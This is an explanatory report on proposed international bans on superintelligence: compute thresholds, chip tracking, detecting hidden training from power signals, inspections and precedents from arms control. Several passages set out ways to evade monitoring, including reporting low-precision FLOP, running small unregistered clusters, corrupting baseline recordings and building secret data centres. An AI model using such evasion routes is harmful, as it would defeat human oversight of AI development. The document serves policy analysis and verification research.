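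Miotti's draft also requires governments to regulate any model above 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 at half speed reaches in about 23 days, so many university projects would need safeguards and perhaps outside audits. The draft doesn't restrict research, but governments would meet in Geneva every year to review the limit, which Miotti expected them to lower as methods improved.

The draft defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now train mostly with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a company could argue that most of its operations didn't count.

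### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre bases permission to build AI on the same three properties as liability. A company could freely train a system that was strong in only one, such as a self-driving car (autonomy) or a program that predicts protein shapes (intelligence). It would have to register a system that was strong in two. For a system strong in all three, a national authority would have to approve a safety plan before training. Before release, the company would have to install an unremovable kill switch and guarantee that the risk of major harm was below a set level. These requirements would in effect ban such systems for as long as no company could give that guarantee, even though the law would contain no outright ban.

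Aguirre would also forbid any model above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit in the newer draft. The higher limit leaves room for large specialised systems and powerful tools, but it relies much more on officials' judgement of the three properties. A further cap would limit an AI system's running speed to 10²⁰ operations a second, about the full speed of 100,000 H100s. Aguirre roughly estimates that OpenAI's o3 needed to run at about that speed to solve a set of abstract puzzles as quickly as a person. GPT-4 needed only about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second to write at the speed of human thought, so the cap would let it write roughly 30,000 times faster.

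Aguirre's way of counting compute closes one gap in the newer draft. Suppose a company uses 10²³ FLOP to train a small model on answers written by a larger model that took 10²⁶ to train. Scher and colleagues count only the operations that adjust the small model's weights, so their total is 10²³. Aguirre counts all the compute that contributed to the small model, so his total is just over 10²⁶. This is a better measure of what the small model may have learned, but inspectors would have to trace where all the training data came from.

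Dangerous specialized programs are the main thing the three properties miss. A program that designs viruses may be neither autonomous nor general, so a company could train it without telling anyone, and officials would have a say only just before its release.

### Bans based on ability

A government could also ban systems with certain abilities directly, instead of relying on proxies such as training compute. Such a ban would cover a dangerous model even if it took little compute to train, and it wouldn't affect a huge but harmless one. Scher and colleagues would prefer this approach in principle, but they rejected it as the main rule because developers can test a model's abilities only after at least some of the training. By then a dangerous model may already exist, and someone could steal its weights.

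The prohibited systems are also hard to define. The Sanders-Casar definition could cover models already on sale if officials compared them with an average adult. Miotti's draft has the same problem because it forbids AI with "human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks". The definition in Article II, an AI that could destroy humanity, would allow every useful product, but officials might not recognise a prohibited system until it acted.

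Four cases show how the proposals differ. The last column assumes a ban on superintelligence with no compute limit.

| Case | 2025 draft agreement | 2023 treaty draft | Aguirre's three properties | Ban by ability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a leading chatbot from 2026 | Legal, on monitored chips | Illegal | Needs a safety guarantee if strong in all three | Depends on the definition |
| Training a weather model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal without an exemption | Illegal | Legal | Legal |
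| Training a virus-design program with 5 × 10²¹ FLOP | Legal without permission | Regulated, or illegal if officials judge it highly dangerous | Legal, but release may need approval | Legal |
| Using a new method to train a superhuman agent with 5 × 10²³ FLOP | Illegal, and inspectors should refuse permission | Illegal | Needs prior approval | Illegal |

All four proposals would restrict the superhuman agent, but enforcing them depends on someone noticing it. Under the 2025 draft, inspectors would refuse permission because the new method wasn't on the approved list, even if they didn't know how capable the agent would be. But a developer who didn't ask for permission could train the agent on sixteen unregistered H100s in about two years, or in one year with 8-bit numbers.

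## How could countries check that others obey a ban?

Countries could check compliance with a ban mainly by tracking AI chips, which are expensive, hard to make and essential for large training runs. Inspectors could already count new chips at the factory and visit known data centres. In 2026 researchers also used a sensor on a chip's power supply to distinguish training from inference, though they tested only one chip at a time. Finding a small secret project, or showing that nobody is doing forbidden research, is much harder.

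| Task | What to measure | Who would do it | State of the method in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count new chips | Factory output and deliveries of parts | Inspectors at factories | Exists, but no treaty requires it |
| Find chips already sold | Sales records and location signals | Chip makers, police and intelligence agencies | Records exist; location checks are prototypes |
| Gather them at known sites | The number of chips at each site | National authorities and foreign inspectors | Exists, but would take a large effort |
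| Confirm what they are doing | Power use, network traffic and code | Inspectors with monitoring devices | Prototypes for single chips; mostly an idea for whole data centres |
| Look for secret projects | Electricity, heat, purchases and tips | Intelligence agencies | Exists, but nobody knows how reliable it would be |

A government that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest link in this chain. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that the chance of catching a violation is therefore roughly the chance of catching it at that link. If inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing illegal training in a registered data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a secret data centre, a careful government would cheat by building a secret one.

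In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated the readiness of 35 measures that governments might need. They rated 15 high (no technological obstacle remained), 12 medium and 8 low (not even a working prototype existed). Most of the high ratings went to familiar work such as tracking shipments, inspecting data centres and spying, and most of the low ones to new technology, such as chips that report their own location or refuse forbidden work. The ratings don't measure political feasibility. Closing a chip factory is rated high, for example, although few governments would want to do it.

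### Counting new chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory beside the processor, and the Dutch company ASML is the only one that sells the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A leading factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build, so a country could hardly build one in secret. China also makes AI chips with older machines, so a full count of AI chips would need inspectors there too.

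Inspectors could compare a factory's declared output with its supplies. An H100, for example, has five working stacks of memory. If memory makers delivered five million stacks and the factory reported 900,000 chips, 500,000 stacks would be missing, enough for another 100,000 chips. Some would be in defective chips, so inspectors would have to count the rejects as well.

Barnett and colleagues also describe the cruder option of halting all production of advanced AI chips. Rival countries could confirm the halt with satellite images and electricity data, without examining what any chip does. But a halt would not affect chips already sold.

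### Finding chips already sold

Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023. Its sales have grown quickly since. Sales records show where most chips first went, but owners resell them and smugglers divert some. If the world had 20 million AI chips and inspectors found 99% of them, they would miss 200,000. Most of those might be scattered or broken, but 10,000 H100s in one secret data centre would be enough to exceed the training limit in MIRI's draft agreement within days.

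A location check could narrow the search. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret key built into the hardware, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 3,000 km and the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China. Replies to several servers would narrow the area further.

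*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a version that uses features already in advanced chips, which manufacturers could turn into an automatic system with a firmware update. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded that such a system was affordable, though not cheap, and would give investigators useful leads. It also found significant shortcomings and recommended physical inspections to follow up the leads. For instance, a chip that stops replying could be stolen, broken or just disconnected.

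In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require location checks on exported chips. A House committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this. It worries that it would lose foreign customers' trust if its chips were tracked, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

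An article in Tech Policy Press objects that a chip's location reveals little about who is using it. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is a serious problem for export controls, which depend on who the customer is, but it matters less for a worldwide ban, which would prohibit the same training runs no matter who ordered them.

### Telling training from inference

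Once owners have moved their chips to registered sites, inspectors can count them and use cameras and seals to make sure none leave. A rule that the chips must stay switched off is the easiest to check, since a power meter is almost enough to verify it. But MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing chatbots, so inspectors would have to tell permitted inference from forbidden training on the same chips.

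Only training adjusts a model's weights, which leaves a pattern in the electric current. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a test with a sensor attached to the power supply of one Nvidia H200. The researchers made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained models, ran them or did other work. A program that learned from these recordings identified the type of work correctly 97% of the time, even for models that were new to it. The researchers then tried four ways of making training look like running a model, and an improved detector caught at least 98% of these attempts.

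Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no examples of cheating. Inspectors first record a chip's supply current while it does permitted work, and a monitor then raises an alarm when the current differs from those recordings. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, if the operator corrupted the first recordings, the monitor could miss hidden training without showing any sign of a fault.

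At the rate in Kimpson's test, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could probably ignore most of them, because a large training run would set off alarms on many chips at once and continue for days, but neither study tested this on a cluster.

Other measurements are cheaper but less trustworthy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used chips' own readings of power, temperature and activity to detect training with 98% accuracy across nine types of chip. But the operator's software reports those readings, so a government could falsify them. Inspectors could also measure the power use of a whole building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested this on five kinds of work that have the same rhythm as training but don't train a model. Every detection rule wrongly classified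 all five as training at least 97% of the time. Inspectors might therefore use a building's power use to decide where to look, but it wouldn't prove a violation.

A low training limit also means that checks must account for almost all of a large data centre's work. At half speed, a data centre with 100,000 H100s performs about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If 1% of its work went unexplained for 30 days, the unexplained work would total about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, more than the draft agreement allows for one training run.

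*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the distinction between training a model and running it may also become less useful, because models gain more of their ability from computing done while they answer. Reinforcement learning mixes the two, since the model has to produce many answers before its weights change.

### Six layers of checks

Several imperfect checks can make up for one another's faults. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect every kind of violation.

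| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of what they run | Flaws are common and often impossible to repair |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Physical sensors | Inspectors compare power use and other signals with the declared work | Measurements are imprecise |
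| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations in confidence | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

The last three layers need no new technology, so governments could start using them quickly. In 2025, Baker and colleagues thought a determined government could probably get around the first three until researchers solved a long list of problems.

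Security features inside the chips would give inspectors the most detail. But Intel reported that in 2024 people found 55 weaknesses in such features from Intel and its competitor AMD. If AI chips turned out to have a flaw that software couldn't fix, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Besides using the physical sensors, inspectors could repeat parts of a declared training run. The developer would hand over records of the run, and inspectors would rerun randomly chosen pieces on computers they trusted. If 5% of the pieces were false, checking 60 random pieces would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of exposing at least one false one. This works only if a false record fails the check, and researchers are still looking for reliable ways to recognise forged records.

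In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that countries could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after a few years of serious work. They favoured devices outside the chips, which governments might be able to design and install after several months of concentrated effort. New features inside chips would take several years to spread, because manufacturers would have to design them and owners replace their old chips.

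Governments that wanted a ban before the verification technology was ready would need more inspectors. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often replace missing technology. MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, follows this approach. It would first give inspectors constant access to the chips, and add on-chip checks later to reduce visits.

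### Looking for secret data centres

An H100 uses up to 700 watts, or about twice that including its share of the power for servers and cooling. A secret site with 100,000 of them would use about 140 megawatts, as much as more than 100,000 American homes. It would need power lines, transformers and cooling equipment that satellites could photograph, and its heat might show up in infrared images. A site with 10,000 H100s would use about 14 megawatts, no more than many factories use. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered, would use about 22 kilowatts, less than a fast charger for electric cars.

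Satellites and electricity records are useful mainly for finding the largest sites. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to their six layers of verification, because a government could conceal a data centre. But concealing one usually costs more and requires more contractors and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it.

Baker and colleagues designed their system for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The draft agreement needs checks that can catch much smaller and shorter projects. A secret cluster of 1,000 H100s could exceed the agreement's training limit in about 23 days, and no published method can reliably find a cluster of that size from outside. The best defence would be an accurate count of chips from the factory onwards and tips from people who knew about the project.

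### Why research is harder to check

Research leaves much less physical evidence than a data centre. A few people can invent a better training method and carry it across a border in their heads. Permitted and forbidden research also use much the same software and equipment. Chip limits help a little, because researchers usually need large experiments to test whether a new method works at the frontier, but a small experiment may be enough to discover the method.

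Inspectors would therefore depend mainly on insiders to report violations. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99²⁸⁷, or about 94%. For a team of 20, it would be about 18%. The real chances would not be independent, because a government that chose loyal people and watched them closely would make everyone less likely to talk.

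A formal programme could raise these chances. Baker and colleagues suggest anonymous reports, financial rewards and regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors. Inspectors could also interview employees separately and compare their answers. To protect other secrets, both sides would agree on a narrow list of questions. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

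Governments could also track the few hundred leading researchers, a method Barnett and colleagues rate as technologically ready. If a dozen of them stopped publishing and moved to the same city, intelligence agencies would have a reason to investigate. But tracking would miss talented newcomers and put innocent people under surveillance.

AI could weaken all these methods by doing more of the research itself, so that a secret project would need fewer people. Barnett and colleagues suggest that developers instruct their models not to help with forbidden research. This would be useful for models that a company runs on its own servers, but not for models whose weights are public.

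### What rivals accepted under START

The United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other but accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear forces under the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, which they signed in 1991. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads. The two governments exchanged data on their missiles and bombers twice a year, gave each one an identification number and reported when they moved them. Each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory.

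At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile and the hosts opened its nose. The hosts had covered the warheads so the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Americans also watched the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, from 1988 to 2009, first under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and later under START I. Harack and colleagues note that better verification methods helped make the 1987 treaty possible.

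Each government accepted these inspections partly because it got the same access in return. Satellites had already photographed the missile silos, so showing them to inspectors gave little away. Small violations would also have achieved little, because ten hidden warheads would hardly have changed the balance between countries with 1,550 each.

The methods for counting missiles would suit AI chips quite well. Inspectors could watch factory gates, record serial numbers and make surprise visits. But there are millions of AI chips, mostly in private hands, and the same chip can run a legal chatbot or train an illegal model. A single secret training run could also matter far more than ten warheads, so a ban on superintelligence would need more reliable checks than START did.

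START's inspections also depended on continued cooperation. The two countries stopped them in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the treaty expired three years later.

### Military sites, spying and trade secrets

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work and would not want foreign inspectors nearby, but exempting these organisations from inspection would leave a large gap. Harack and colleagues suggest that governments keep AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors can visit without seeing weapons. They also propose research into data centres built inside shipping containers, which inspectors could check before the owner moved them to a secret location. Inspectors would still need a way to monitor the containers after the move.

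Inspectors could be spies, and their sensors could contain hidden microphones or a way to sabotage the chips. Baker and colleagues recommend simple devices with published designs. Both sides would examine these devices and occasionally take them apart. Officials from the host country would accompany inspectors everywhere, as they did in nuclear inspections. A list of data centres might also help an enemy choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

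Companies would worry most about their models and training methods, which competitors could copy. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard together:

1. As a model trains, equipment at the company's data centre calculates short codes from the data and the program. Changing the data would change the codes, but the codes don't reveal the data.
2. The company later takes the full records to the neutral data centre, where a computer checks that they match the codes.
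3. The inspectors' tests run on the records there, and only the results leave the building.

The inspectors could keep their tests secret too. This would make it harder for a company to prepare a model just to pass them. It would also help keep dangerous information from spreading, since a test for knowledge of biological weapons might contain some.

Part of this technology already works. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined, in which each organisation could check the program that would run on the others' private data without seeing the data. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use this approach widely today for ordinary commercial models. But it relies on security features that manufacturers designed for business customers, and he doubts they would withstand a determined attack by the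 United States or China. The neutral data centre would need much stronger protection, and nobody has built one yet.

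## How have bans on other dangerous technologies fared?

International bans have slowed the spread of several dangerous technologies, but governments have secretly broken all three of the main treaties on weapons of mass destruction. The most successful ban covered ozone-damaging chemicals, which industry could replace at a modest cost. Frontier AI is more like nuclear weapons, because it has few suppliers, great military value and no full substitute. Four countries besides the original five now have nuclear weapons, and a similar failure rate could defeat a ban on superintelligence.

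### Biological weapons: a ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce, acquire or keep biological weapons. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) lists 189 member countries, but no international organisation enforces the treaty, and its support unit has four staff. Members are supposed to report on their laboratories and disease outbreaks every year, but many don't. A country that suspects another of cheating can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any permanent member of the council can veto the investigation.

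When the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, it was already doing what the convention forbade, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). Its leaders had just approved a much larger programme to make bacteria and viruses into better weapons through genetic engineering. Nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on it under civilian cover, and foreign governments learned its full size only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992 (*Bioweapons from Russia*, Issues in Science and Technology). In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no inspectors had the right to check. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, but later Russian officials have denied it.

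President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but the KGB, the Soviet security service, told Soviet scientists that it was continuing in secret. American officials let journalists watch the weapons being destroyed, and a Soviet delegation toured the former laboratories in 1972 but complained that the visit was superficial. The United States had also undermined its own credibility. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes an American deception campaign in the late 1960s that falsely hinted at a secret programme. Zilinskas thinks Soviet intelligence chiefs must have known the truth but didn't necessarily pass it on. Inspections would therefore have removed an excuse for cheating, but the generals and scientists who wanted the Soviet programme might have found another.

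Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections in the 1990s. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. Members put verification back on the agenda in 2022. In September 2026 they were still negotiating and had five days of talks left to finish their recommendations, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

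### Chemical weapons: inspectors and small quantities

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making, storing and using chemical weapons, and it has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its inspectors visit chemical factories and watch countries destroy the weapons they have declared. By July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in total. Any member can also demand a surprise inspection of another member's territory, but none has done so.

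Syria was the worst violator of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But it had not declared everything, and its air force used sarin again in 2017. Russia declared and destroyed the world's largest stockpile, but Britain blames it for using the nerve agent Novichok against a former spy in England in 2018. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

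Chemical weapons inspectors could eliminate arsenals because armies need tonnes of a chemical to fight a war, but they couldn't prevent a laboratory from making the few grams needed for an assassination. The draft AI treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* copies the structure of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and the treaty's inspectors would have the same difficulty with small clusters of chips. If a small cluster were enough to train a superintelligence, it could do far more damage than a few grams of a chemical weapon.

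### Nuclear weapons: from five countries to nine

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970. It recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, the Soviet Union, now Russia, Britain, France and China), which promise to pursue disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) puts the membership at 191. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure the uranium and plutonium at declared sites. Iraq, a member, ran a secret weapons programme that the agency discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Many countries then gave inspectors wider powers.

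India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa built six bombs but dismantled them before joining in 1991. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) counts nine nuclear-armed countries with about 12,187 warheads.

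Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Today only four of the roughly 190 countries outside the original five do, or about 2%. Controls on nuclear materials helped, and countries such as Japan and West Germany could rely on American protection instead of building their own bombs. But if 2% of countries broke a ban on superintelligence, there would be about four illegal projects. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares the danger of even one superintelligence to that of a mass nuclear war.

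The NPT also asked much less of the leading countries than an AI ban would. It let them keep their weapons while they negotiated, whereas an AI ban would require the United States and China to stop first. The nuclear powers' failure to disarm has weakened the treaty, although it remains in force. In May 2026 its members failed to agree on a document at a third consecutive review conference, after disputes over Iran's nuclear programme and the US-Israeli war on Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* (2026).

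### Chemicals that damage the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 first limited and then banned the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Member governments report how much they produce and trade, and they agreed to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Richer members pay into a fund that helps poorer ones switch to other chemicals. Every UN member has joined, production of the banned substances has fallen by about 99%, and the ozone layer is recovering.

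Scientists measure these gases in the air, so verifying compliance doesn't depend only on governments' honesty. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries claimed to have almost stopped making it. Researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. China's government then acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. Even with such good evidence, the violation lasted for years, and a secret AI training run would have to be caught much sooner.

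The ban was also cheap to comply with. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it could sell the replacements.

### Restraint among scientists

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried, for example, that the experiments could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. Nobody inspected laboratories, but few scientists could do the work, and most of them knew one another and depended on public funding. No one is known to have openly defied the pause. It ended in February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules that let most of the experiments resume. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was building its secret weapons programme around the same techniques.

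In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause training of the most powerful models for six months, but no leading company stopped. Berg and his colleagues, by contrast, were asking for a delay in their own research, and they weren't competing for billions of dollars in investment.

The norm against heritable gene editing, which makes changes that children can pass on to their descendants, has lasted longer. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to protect them from HIV. No worldwide treaty forbids heritable editing, but dozens of countries do, and scientists widely condemned him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, but the authorities had failed to detect the experiment before the girls were born. Couples can usually avoid passing on a genetic disease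 by screening their embryos, so few people need the banned technique. Even so, American start-ups began raising money for research on embryo editing in 2025.

### How frontier AI compares

| Technology | Suppliers | Detection | Military value | Substitute | Harm to violator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Many possible | Hard | Disputed | Other weapons | Infection can spread to its own people |
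| Chemical weapons | Many possible | Easier for large stocks | Limited against prepared troops | Other weapons | Small |
| Nuclear weapons | Few | Easier for materials than for hidden bombs | Very high | Protection by an ally | Risk of sanctions or attack |
| CFCs | Few large producers | Easy from air samples | Low | Other chemicals | A small share of the global harm |
| Recombinant DNA (1974) | Few laboratories | Hard | Potentially high | Other research | Infection of laboratory staff |
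| Heritable gene editing | Many possible clinics | Hard before birth | Low | Embryo screening | Mainly to the child |
| Frontier AI | Few for chips and new models; many for public models | Easier for large sites | Very high if controllable | Partial | Possibly total, but disputed |

The small number of chip makers and leading developers makes an AI ban more workable. This advantage is smaller for models with public weights, because anyone with a few chips can try to improve them.

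AI training is harder to detect than nuclear power. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* notes that a nuclear plant is easy to recognise during construction, whereas a data centre training an AI may look like one updating a search engine. Power sensors could help, but only on chips that inspectors can reach.

Military value has often decided whether governments accept a ban. The United States gave up biological weapons partly because officials thought they had little military use. Zilinskas reports that some Soviet defence officials also saw no need for them because the country's nuclear strength was growing, but they lost the argument. Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, a precedent cited in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but armies gave up little by agreeing. They would give up much more under an AI ban, because frontier AI can already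 break into well-defended networks. Supporters of a ban answer that a superintelligence nobody could control would be useless as a weapon.

Whether a substitute exists is also disputed. Aguirre thinks specialised AI tools could provide most of the benefits people want, but these tools would not be adequate for a company that wants one system to replace most of its employees.

The biggest disagreement is about whether the risk of harming themselves deters violators. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace argues that a superintelligence likely to destroy the world would be worthless to its makers, so they would have no economic reason to build it. This argument holds only if the makers believe the danger is real and can't be fixed. Soviet leaders had clear evidence that their biological research could kill their own people. Zilinskas describes how a researcher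 infected himself with plague in 1937 and travelled to Moscow, where he and two others died. The government moved the institute to an island and continued the work.

### Did accidents end airships and nuclear power?

Cappelen and colleagues suggest that an AI accident might lead to a ban. They say the *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, and that nobody has built an American nuclear plant "from scratch" since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

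The *Hindenburg*, a German airship filled with hydrogen, caught fire in 1937, and 36 people died. Commercial passenger flights by large airships soon ended, but no worldwide ban followed. The US Navy flew helium airships until 1962, and companies are still developing new ones. Britain had already abandoned its airship programme after a crash in 1930, and faster aeroplanes began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in 1939. The *Hindenburg* fire probably hastened the decline of a technology that already had a better substitute. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists airships only as a plausible case of restraint that it has not investigated.

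The nuclear claim is wrong if it refers to reactors. Builders poured the first concrete for two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2013, and they began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024. This shows that the accident did not stop construction permanently, although Cappelen and colleagues could reply that Vogtle was not a completely new plant, since it already had two older reactors. The new reactors cost more than $30 billion, over twice the original estimate, so expense may be a greater obstacle than public fear.

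The slowdown in US nuclear construction began before the Three Mile Island accident. AI Impacts dates the rise in costs and opposition to about 1970, and utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. After the accident, companies finished many reactors already under construction, and the number operating in the United States rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990. The accident led to stricter safety rules and more public opposition, which made new projects harder, but it was only one cause of the decline.

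Nuclear accidents have turned some countries against nuclear power but not others. Italians voted against it in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided to phase out its reactors after Fukushima, closing the last ones in 2023. Yet Ukraine kept other reactors at Chernobyl running until 2000, and China has built dozens since. If governments reacted to an AI accident in the same way, some would ban frontier training while others carried on.

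### Technologies that people chose not to pursue

Grace argues more broadly that countries do not inevitably build every valuable technology. She lists technologies that people slowed or avoided for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, fracking, human cloning and geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate). From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators also banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. These cases suggest that rules and social disapproval can outweigh large incentives.

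The list is weak evidence about how often restraint succeeds. Grace presents the examples as guesses, and many involve delays rather than lasting bans. Her organisation, AI Impacts, started a larger collection but had investigated only three cases by October 2023: nuclear power, geoengineering and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, researchers find candidates partly by brainstorming and asking other people. Because they look for successful restraint, the collection can't show how many attempts failed.

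It is also often unclear who gave up the benefits. AI Impacts estimates that cooling the planet through geoengineering could provide $1 trillion to $10 trillion in benefits a year for $1 billion to $10 billion. But most of the benefit would go to people who hadn't paid for it, so no company could expect to collect trillions. AI companies can charge their customers directly, so they have a stronger reason to resist a ban.

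Geoengineering also shows how quickly a taboo can weaken. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on discussing it in 2006, the number of papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold in two years.

Cappelen and colleagues add that none of their examples of restraint has lasted a thousand years, and they consider human survival over a span at least that long. A ban with a 1% chance of collapsing each year would have a 61% chance of lasting 50 years but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000. The record is more encouraging for a ban like MIRI's, which might need to last only a few decades.

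## What could bring rival governments to agree to a ban?

Rival governments would have good reason to agree to a ban if they all thought the danger was large and each expected the others to stop. A serious accident, mass unemployment or pressure from other countries might bring this about. By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to warn each other of AI incidents, but had not agreed to limit development. Scientists, campaigners and some lawmakers were calling for a ban, while most of the governments that were worried about the danger were asking for common tests and standards.

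### Two states that can race or stop

Suppose two states must each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or stop. If only one races, it gains 20 and the other loses 20. If both race or both stop, neither gets ahead, which is worth 0. If anyone races, a catastrophe follows with probability p and costs each state 100. One state's expected results are:

| Its choice | The other stops | The other races |
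|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | −20 − 100p |
| Race | 20 − 100p | −100p |

If the other state races, racing is better by 20, because the danger exists either way. If the other stops, racing is better only when p is below 0.2. Below that level, each state will race whatever it expects the other to do. At p = 0.1, both race and each expects to lose 10, although neither would lose anything if both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

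Above p = 0.2, stopping is the best reply to a state that stops, and racing is still the best reply to one that races. The choice then depends on trust. If q is the probability that the other state will stop, the expected results are:

Stop: (1 − q) × (−20 − 100p)

Race: 20q − 100p

Stopping is at least as good as racing when q ≥ 0.2 ÷ p. At p = 0.3, a state should stop only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. At p = 0.5, it needs to be only 40% sure. So even a government that is very worried about AI may keep racing because it doesn't trust its rival to stop.

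Both governments have to be worried enough about AI catastrophe to agree to a ban. If American leaders put the probability of catastrophe at 10% and Chinese leaders put it at 40%, the Americans will race regardless. The Chinese will expect this and race too.

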